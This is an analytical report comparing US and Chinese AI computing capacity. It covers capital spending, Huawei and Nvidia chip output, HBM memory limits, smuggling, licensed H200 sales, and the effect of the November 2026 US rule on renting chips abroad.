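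The calculation assumes that, without the controls, Chinese buyers would pay what Americans pay, but in Dean's table Google's cost is 13 percent below Microsoft's. The 60 percent figure is also more than a year old. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's best server for the same performance, which might double the manufacturing cost. At double the price, the gap in yearly additions is a factor of 11.3. At eight times the price, as on Goofish, it would be a factor of 45, but those are asking prices for single servers that Nvidia is not legally allowed to sell in China, and data centre operators do not buy in bulk that way.

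Applying the same server share to both countries probably overstates the gap. Rhodium's figure already excludes spending unrelated to AI, and Moody's notes that land, construction and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China, so more of each yuan can go to chips. According to Goldman Sachs, Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75 percent of their capex on foreign chips alone. If servers make up 75 percent of the Chinese total and 57 percent of the American total, the gap in yearly additions falls from 9.0 to 6.9.

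### Errors in the conversion

A rising budget may only reflect rising prices. BOFIT reports that China's integrated circuit imports in January–July 2026 were up 58 percent by value from a year earlier, but only about 8 percent by volume. The average price therefore rose by around 46 percent, partly because memory has become much more expensive and perhaps partly because buyers chose better chips. If AI server prices rose as much, Chinese companies would get only about 37 percent more compute for twice the money. Feng's sources gave memory costs as one reason for ByteDance's bigger budget. Since American companies face the same memory prices, inflation distorts each country's growth more than the ratio between the two countries' spending. The yuan has also risen by about 5 percent against the dollar since late 2025, which makes Chinese growth look a little faster in dollars.

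The crudest mistake is to count spending on buildings as spending on chips. Dividing all $785 billion by $18,000 gives 44 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the estimate of US production. Leases complicate the correction because leased buildings are in the landlord's capex, not the tenant's. China's largest hyperscaler leases about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so it can spend a larger share of its own capex on servers. American companies lease heavily too. According to Moody's, five of them have committed $1 trillion to data-centre leases that have not started, none of which is in their capex today.

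The gap between spending money and having working chips can be a year or more. Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*, calculates that GDS, one of the data-centre companies in Rhodium's survey, will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion that year and owe its suppliers the rest. Its data halls then take 12 months to fill. VNET, a competitor, has 330 megawatts of capacity that customers are not yet using. In the United States, Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make construction slower and more expensive in 2027, so some of that year's trillion dollars of spending will become usable compute only in 2028.

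A company's capex doesn't include the chips it rents. When ByteDance rents from Oracle, the servers are in Oracle's budget and add to the American total. Tencent is an example of how much the Chinese total may leave out. In the second quarter of 2026 it made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, almost as much as its capex of 59 billion, and recorded them under operating cash flow. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026) describes them as advance payments for computing capacity. A forecaster who counts only capex misses about half of what Tencent spent on compute in that quarter.

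### Whether chips or money hold China back

McGuire blames low Chinese capital spending on the chip shortage, but Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run.

Rhodium's own account of the past two years mostly supports McGuire. Tencent's capex fell gradually during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba could make its own and had better access to data centres abroad. In 2026 the supply of Chinese-made chips grew and Nvidia's H200 became easier to get, and Tencent's capex for the June quarter was 176 percent higher than a year before. GMT8 Press' *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* reports that Alibaba's chief, Wu Yongming, warned in late 2025 that even the fastest possible server deployment could not meet demand. In November 2026, when Washington restricted the renting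 of chips abroad, Tencent and Alibaba both said their AI growth would slow.

The case that finance limits China's AI spending starts with revenue. China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 percent of what Rhodium expects companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The rest has to come from outside financing or from shopping, advertising and games, and Chinese households are spending cautiously. In the June quarter, Alibaba's capex was 68 billion yuan, while its operations generated 23 billion yuan in cash. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* notes that Alibaba's net profit fell 75 percent. The company then sold $10.2 billion of new shares. ByteDance had planned to pay for most of its expansion from about $50 billion of profit, but it later signed a $29.6 billion loan.

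American companies are short of cash as well. The free cash flow of the five biggest, the cash left after capex, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They made up the difference by raising $163 billion of debt in those six months, mainly through long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies depend more on bank loans and share sales, and the STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology shares, lost 43 percent between late July and November. But the Chinese companies have barely used the bond market yet. Moody's thinks that cash reserves in both countries can cover 12 to 24 months of heavy spending.

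DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, once said that money had never been the problem. But he later told investors on a call, according to a leaked transcript obtained by the New York Times, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now." He also said DeepSeek would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. A company that has to buy four chips instead of one runs out of money sooner, so the export controls may explain part of the financing problem.

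For 2025 and 2026, chips look like a tighter limit than money. Chinese companies doubled their spending when more chips became available, even though their cash flow was worsening. From 2027, Wright may well be right that money is the tighter limit, because companies cannot keep doubling their capex with so little AI revenue and a weak stock market.

The two views lead to quite different forecasts if the United States eases its controls. If money is the limit and Chinese companies can buy American chips freely, their budget stays at $139 billion, the 60 percent premium disappears, and the gap in yearly additions falls from 9.0 to 5.6. If Nvidia passed on the whole 25 percent fee that Washington charges on H200 sales, the gap would be about 7.

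If chip supply is what limits Chinese companies, access to Nvidia's chips would lead them to spend more in total as well as pay less for computing power. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in a year. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so Chinese companies would add three million H100-equivalents to the 1.4 to 2.8 million in the worked example. The gap in yearly additions would drop to between 3 and 4.5, and lower still if Nvidia diverted those chips from American customers. At $18,000 per H200 plus the fee, the servers would cost about $68 billion, an addition equal to half of China's 2026 capex. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent were raising or considering only $57 billion or so in the autumn of 2026. Even if McGuire is right that chips are the limit now, companies might struggle to pay for that many.

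Chinese companies' access to US chips also depends on Beijing. In May 2026, months after Washington had approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government was still not letting companies import it. Shipments began only in August, and Rhodium expected them to raise Chinese capex in the second half of the year.

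## Estimating China's domestic chip output

Under the previous section's assumptions, Chinese companies' 2026 budgets would buy 1.4 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, will produce 880,000 that year, roughly a third to two-thirds of what those budgets would buy. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million, about 26 times as many as Huawei. Other estimates of Huawei's output range from 155,000 to 1.3 million, and much of the disagreement is about memory.

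All these figures count chips that Huawei and its suppliers finish in China, even if some of the parts are foreign.

### From wafers to finished chips

A finished AI chip is a package that holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, next to several stacks of HBM. A factory prints the dies on silicon wafers and discards the ones with defects. The share that works is the yield. Another factory mounts the good dies and the memory in the package, and some packages fail too. Since a shortage at any step holds back the total, a forecaster works out how many chips each supply would allow and keeps the smallest number:

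Compute output = smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity) × packaging yield × performance per chip

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. Bigger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 percent on a small phone chip (137 mm²) yields 12 percent on an 800 mm² die. The same defect rate implies a yield of about 35 percent at 400 mm². A standard wafer has room for around 140 dies of that size, so about 50 would be good, enough for 25 chips.

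3DTested reports a projection that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If a third of those wafers went to Ascend chips, they would provide enough logic dies for 6 million chips a year. Even if the yield were half what this estimate assumes, there would be twice as many dies as Huawei needs for the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to finish.

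HBM is much scarcer. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs eight of them. Epoch AI estimates what was left for 2026 as follows:

1. Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. It used 7.6 million of them to make about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 older 910Bs, which need four stacks each. One package in five failed.
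3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs (2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8).

Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000 because smuggled HBM probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The number of dies is a poor guide to the number of finished chips when memory is this scarce. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.5 million would be enough for 750,000 chips. Counting each die as a chip would overstate Huawei's output by a factor of 5 to 7.5.

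SemiAnalysis also published a much higher figure of 805,000 Ascend chips for the year in September 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The lower estimate may leave out chips made with stockpiled foreign parts. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million logic dies, in violation of export controls, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. A forecaster who extends the growth of 2024 and 2025 therefore assumes that Huawei can replace both foreign stockpiles with Chinese parts.

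### McGuire's forecast to 2027

McGuire's December 2025 forecast multiplies the number of chips each company makes by each chip's total processing performance. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 910Cs in 2025, a million chips in 2026 (half 910Cs and half 950s) and 2 million 950s in 2027. The high case doubles all three figures. For Nvidia, McGuire starts from 4.5 million chips in 2025, based on a statement by its chief executive, and adds 50 percent a year. McGuire assumes each new Nvidia design makes up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

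| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Compute gap, high case | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Gap in number of chips, high case | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
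| Gap in average performance per chip | 3.6 | 7.4 | 20 |

The last two rows multiply to give the compute gap. They are approximate, because they rely on McGuire's rounded percentages.

In the high case, Huawei gains quickly on Nvidia in the number of chips, but its compute as a share of Nvidia's still falls by more than half, entirely because the gap in chip quality widens. If the average Nvidia chip stayed 3.6 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip, Huawei would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2027 instead of 2 percent. The median case has the same quality gap but half as many Huawei chips, so Nvidia's compute is 40 times Huawei's in 2025, 50 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2027.

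McGuire took the performance figures from the two companies' public roadmaps. On paper, the Ascend 950 is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C, which McGuire reads as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make good chips in volume. Epoch AI attributes the drop to Huawei shrinking the dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm² to improve yield. At the defect rate in the example above, a wafer produces about 3.5 times as many working dies at the smaller size. A 950 has about 0.5 H100-equivalents of compute and a 910C about 0.8, so Huawei gets roughly twice as much compute from each wafer with the 950, though this helps less while memory limits chip output.

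Advertised performance also makes Huawei's chips look closer to Nvidia's than they are. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is 80 percent as high. If other Ascend chips fall short to the same degree, the real quality gap is about a third bigger than the table shows.

### Estimates for 2026

In H100-equivalents, the estimates for 2026 compare like this:

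| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, quoted by Hudson Institute | 155,000–400,000 | 17 million, all producers | 43–111 |
| McGuire, median case | 650,000 | about 33 million, Nvidia only | 50 |
| Epoch AI, median | 880,000 | 23 million, Nvidia only | 26 |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | about 33 million, Nvidia only | 25 |

McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's median give almost the same gap because Epoch AI expects a third less compute from Huawei but also less from Nvidia.

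Epoch AI builds its estimate up from the memory available for each kind of chip:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

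Half of the chips avoid the HBM shortage because they don't use HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, and has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt, because bandwidth matters less there. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's total drops to 500,000 H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of the Institute for Progress range, so the Institute may not have allowed for a chip of this kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would be 120,000 H100-equivalents and the gap would be nearly 200-fold.

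Huawei's Horinger data centre provides a rough physical check on estimates of the company's chip output. Epoch AI follows its construction in satellite images and treats moving fans on the cooling towers as a sign that a building is in use. It estimates that the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, and another building should bring it to 104,000 by late December. The 85,000 added during the year would be about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, but more than half of the Institute for Progress's low estimate. Huawei also supplies hundreds of other customers, so the low estimate is hard to believe unless Horinger mostly uses chips made in earlier years.

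Horinger's falling compute per megawatt also reflects the widening quality gap. Its expansion to early 2028 works out at about 330 H100-equivalents per new megawatt of IT power. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's profile of a site in Nebraska, projects growth to the third quarter of 2028 that works out at about 4,500 H100-equivalents per new megawatt.

### How the 2025 forecasts have held up

McGuire's high case for 2025 was much more accurate than the median. McGuire called 800,000 chips twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate of 805,000, and Epoch AI now puts the year's total at 800,000. The US Commerce Department had expected all of China to produce 200,000. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites data from the market-research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in China in the first half of 2025 alone.

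IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026. If Huawei ships as many in the second half, its total for the year will be 1.14 million, slightly above McGuire's median case and far below the high case of 2 million. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

Huawei's chip output depends partly on CXMT, China's biggest memory maker. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT was on track to make HBM3, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026. In October, the company was about to begin limited production of the newer HBM3E, with a yield of 20 to 30 percent, according to Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70 percent. One of Popa's sources said that in testing,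 CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

Epoch AI's model uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will be devoting 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. At a 25 percent yield, they would produce about as much usable HBM as 11,000 wafers at SK Hynix's yield. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei is shipping its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer. If the 240,000 chips Epoch AI expected to contain Chinese HBM are delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output falls to 760,000 H100-equivalents and the gap rises from 26 to 30.

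Rising prices also suggest a shortage. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. The price of the 950DT rose 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which TechNode (2026) says depends on Huawei's production capacity. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

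Huawei's chips may improve sooner than McGuire forecast. He expected the next chip, the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch one version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028. Huawei promises that each generation will double the performance of the last. If half of the 4 million chips in McGuire's high case for 2027 were 960s, Huawei's compute would equal 3 percent of Nvidia's instead of 2 percent, and if all of them were, 4 percent. But SMIC's best process in mass production still fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

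McGuire also left out every chip designer except Huawei and Nvidia, reasoning that including the others would probably widen the gap. This was based on an estimate that Cambricon would add 12 percent to Huawei's compute in 2025, while Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's. The Chinese figure now looks too low. IDC's figures imply that Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together shipped about 390,000 chips in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds as many as Huawei. If those chips are as powerful as Huawei's on average, and Google still adds a third to Nvidia's output, Epoch AI's 26-fold gap becomes a 21-fold gap between the two countries. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, which would make the gap 28-fold.

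### The case for faster growth

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote in a note that "the effective gap is narrowing", because Huawei and others are improving their packaging, networking and software as well as the chips themselves. Progress in memory could matter even more. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose more than 500 percent on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July 2026, and by the end of the week the company was valued at $523 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so money for new factories should be easy to find. The research firm Citrini expects China's total capacity for DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM, to reach about 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030, as Tom's Hardware reports. Chinese companies' plants already running or in preparation would provide about 600,000 of those.

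Epoch AI's model also has Chinese memory production growing fast. Counting only Chinese HBM on Huawei's side, it divides the compute gap between Nvidia and Huawei in two:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Compute gap | nearly 200 | about 100 |

Huawei's memory supply improves almost sevenfold relative to Nvidia's, but the compute gap only halves because Nvidia gets increasingly more compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, chip quality is nearly as big a problem for Huawei as memory. Huawei does better on total memory bandwidth, where the gap falls from 71 to 32, so it should catch up more in serving users than in training.

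Huawei also compensates for its weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs for a total of about 310 H100-equivalents, which makes it more powerful than Nvidia's standard rack of 72 B300s, with about 180. The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link 8,192 chips. Networking affects how much useful work a customer gets from the chips, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. The million or so 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs, even if Huawei sold none separately.

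The gain also depends on software. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In a SuperPoD, data for distant chips has to travel over shared links that can become congested, so programmers need to keep most of the traffic local. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascends and could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve fairly quickly, since these developers are short of compute and have a strong incentive to help fix it.

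### Why self-sufficiency can rise while China's share falls

Optimists often cite China's self-sufficiency ratio, the share of the AI chips bought in China that Chinese companies make. In Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect China to become almost self-sufficient. The ratio has been rising. According to IDC's data, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by 86 percent. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined shipments rose from 20 percent to 46 percent.

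Over about the same period, in McGuire's high case, Huawei's compute falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent. These two trends are compatible because the self-sufficiency ratio compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's sales in China, while the compute share compares them with everything Nvidia makes. Nvidia lost sales in China and grew much faster elsewhere. Even if Huawei had shipped no more chips than the year before, the fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales would have raised the ratio from 20 to 31 percent.

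The self-sufficiency ratio also counts weak and strong chips equally. IDC's shipment data probably miss smuggled chips, and including them would lower the ratio. Nor does the ratio measure how many chips a country makes, since a country that imported none would be 100 percent self-sufficient even if it made very few.

The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so American chips would add to China's compute and not merely replace Huawei's. If China had imported the three million H200s of McGuire's export scenario in 2026, on top of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei would have supplied only 23 percent of the combined computing power.

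## Adding imported, smuggled and rented chips

Pilz and Khan project that Chinese companies will have access to about 2 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's entire output for the year would amount to less than a fifth of that, even by Epoch AI's estimate, which is one of the higher ones. Much of the rest is foreign hardware that Chinese companies bought legally in earlier years, smuggled in, or rent abroad.

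Separate estimates of these sources add up to a similar total:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025 | just over 1 million | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled in through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Licensed H200s delivered by August 2026 | 20,000 | Press reports |
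| Chips rented abroad, end of 2026 | 1.7 million | Pilz and Khan |
| Total | about 4.3 million | |

The table leaves out chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, anything smuggled during 2026, and weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the US limits. Together these could easily supply the missing 700,000. The total varies from 3.9 million to 5.2 million depending on the smuggling estimate alone.

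### Older chips and dies made in Taiwan

Past legal purchases are the easiest part to estimate, but how long old chips stay useful is less clear. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), developers have trained frontier models on each recent generation of chips for about four years. The A100, released in 2020, is past that age, and the H800 is from the same generation as the H100, released in 2022. Both can still run models for users after they are too old for frontier training.

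Some of Huawei's "Chinese" chips also contain stockpiled foreign parts. The 2.9 million logic dies Huawei obtained from TSMC would be enough for about 1.2 million Ascend 910Cs, if each chip uses two dies and one package in five fails. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total Ascend production in 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

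Estimates of Huawei's output already include the chips it finished with these dies, so adding the dies as a separate source would count them twice.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers look for evidence of smuggling in discrepancies between records. Nanos and colleagues compare the number of AI chips leaving the supply chain with the number they can find in data centres outside China, and consistently find fewer in the data centres. They also compare trade statistics, in which the value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China.

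The factor of 75 is weaker evidence than it looks. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure, even if the sale was legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

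$11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. That amounts to 550,000 H100-equivalents if each server holds eight B300s, but only 220,000 if each holds eight H200s. Nanos and colleagues believe that even more chips reach China by re-export from the United States, which these numbers would not include.

City Journal reports that two researchers, Grunewald and Fist, expected smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute. So far, renting seems to have provided more, but that could change now that Washington has restricted it.

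### What forecasters expected from licensed sales

In McGuire's export scenario, Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Those chips would account for about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026 and 3 percent in 2027. The earliest China could match the first three million chips with a year of its own production is 2028 or 2029. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, equivalent to only about 2 million H100s. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the first year's H200s equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation when McGuire wrote.

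IFP modelled sales of the B30A, which would have had half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. Its scenarios cover compute obtained during 2026, and the arithmetic is easy to reproduce:

1. American chipmakers produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents. Customers in the United States get three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million.
2. China produces 167,000. With no sales and no smuggling, the compute gap is 5.17 million ÷ 167,000 = 31.
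3. If smugglers get 4 percent of American output, or 276,000, China has 443,000 and the gap falls to 11.7.
4. If China instead buys 26 percent of what Nvidia planned to produce, equal to Nvidia's share of revenue from China before the controls, the gap is 4.0.

Smuggling has such a large effect because Chinese production is so small. Doubling smuggling from 4 to 8 percent would lower the gap to 7.2, while doubling Chinese production with smuggling still at 4 percent would lower it only to 8.5. The 4 percent is an assumption. It comes to 690,000 H100-equivalents in one year, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

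These figures assume that chipmakers produce extra chips to meet Chinese demand. If they cannot, every chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for other customers, and the gap in the third step is 11.2. In the most aggressive scenario, where all American chipmakers sell China chips comparable to the B30A, China obtains 1.1 times as much compute as the United States, a gap of 0.9.

The estimated effect of H200 sales depends on the numerical precision of the calculations. Blackwell chips can work in 4 bits, which makes a B300 three times as fast as it is in 8 bits, but the H200 and Huawei's chips cannot. IFP estimated that with no sales and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much computing power as China in 8 bits, or 49 times as much if American companies made full use of 4 bits. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between 1.3 and 4.0 in 8 bits, or between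 2.1 and 6.7 in 4 bits. IFP also estimated that a Chinese laboratory's H200 training cluster would cost about 50 percent more than an American cluster of equal performance, and assumed that Beijing would pay part of the difference.

### How many H200s arrived

In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200 sales to China possible. Exporters had to show, among other things, that the chips going to China would have no more than half the total processing performance of those shipped to American customers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. By May, the US government had licensed sales to about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com.

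Beijing then held up orders for Nvidia's H200 chips. China's National Development and Reform Commission must approve every purchase (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). In mid-July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

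In the latest delivery count, from August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia reportedly still held around 500,000 H200s, most built for Chinese customers.

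Nvidia did not expect this to change quickly. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's forecast still included no data-centre revenue from China.

The 20,000 delivered chips are 0.7 percent of the three million in McGuire's scenario. In IFP's arithmetic for the B30A, they would add 8,000 B300-equivalents to China's 443,000 and lower the gap from 11.7 to 11.5. If ten companies had each imported their full 100,000, the gap would be 6.1. A forecaster who counted approved chips as delivered would therefore have estimated the American lead at about half its actual size.

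Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026. Weaker cards that comply with US export limits probably explain most of the difference. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes buying these cards and renting abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia compute. By November, both the cards and the rentals were in short supply.

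### Renting abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies rent chips abroad because US rules long let them use advanced chips remotely but not own them. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. For example, a Chinese company could not easily buy Nvidia's best chips for use in Malaysia, but it could rent them from someone who had bought them.

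Pilz and Khan's figures imply that Chinese companies will be renting about 670,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, a third of the compute they use. This estimate, like others of rentals, is uncertain.

The rule that BIS introduced on November 19, 2026 covers much of this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, far too few for frontier training. BIS adds together the chips in data centres that are linked and operate as one.

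The rule also does the following:

- It covers later changes of use, so an operator that already has the chips needs a licence before renting that many to a Chinese customer.
- It gives data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop.
- It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies.
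- It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have foreign factories such as TSMC's produce advanced chips for them.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok, so ByteDance may be able to keep some of its rented chips. The rule requires licences rather than banning renting outright, so its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how closely it checks.

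### How losing rented chips changes the gap

The rule could change the compute gap considerably without changing what either country spends. At the end of 2026, counting chips by the home country of their users:

1. Chinese companies use 2 million B300-equivalents.
2. American companies use 8.1 times as many, or 16.2 million.
3. If Chinese companies lose all 670,000 of their rented B300-equivalents, they have 1.33 million left.
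4. The gap becomes 16.2 million ÷ 1.33 million, or about 12.

If American companies rent the freed chips themselves, the gap is 12.7. If BIS licenses half of the rentals, it is 9.7.

None of this shows up in a capex comparison. The owners have already paid for the rented servers, so the US-to-China spending ratio for 2026 stays at 5.6 in every case.

The new gap of 12 is slightly larger than Pilz and Khan's 11 for chips counted by location, probably because American companies also use chips in other countries. That would also explain why Chinese companies rent half as much compute abroad as they have at home (670,000 ÷ 1.33 million), rather than just over a third, as the two ratios alone imply.

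Replacing the rented chips with Chinese ones would be slow. They amount to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice Huawei's output for 2026.

### Early signs of the rule's effect

Within days of the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

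The effect on AI developers is less clear. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) says that the Chinese developer Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that losing overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. But Reuters first reported Z.ai's delay in late November, when the rule was days old and existing customers still had almost three months to get licences, so some of the trouble probably began earlier. Downing had reported on November 9 that Nvidia was already requiring its overseas cloud partners to reserve 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Moonshot's warning is hypothetical, and the company has an interest in making the rule sound damaging.

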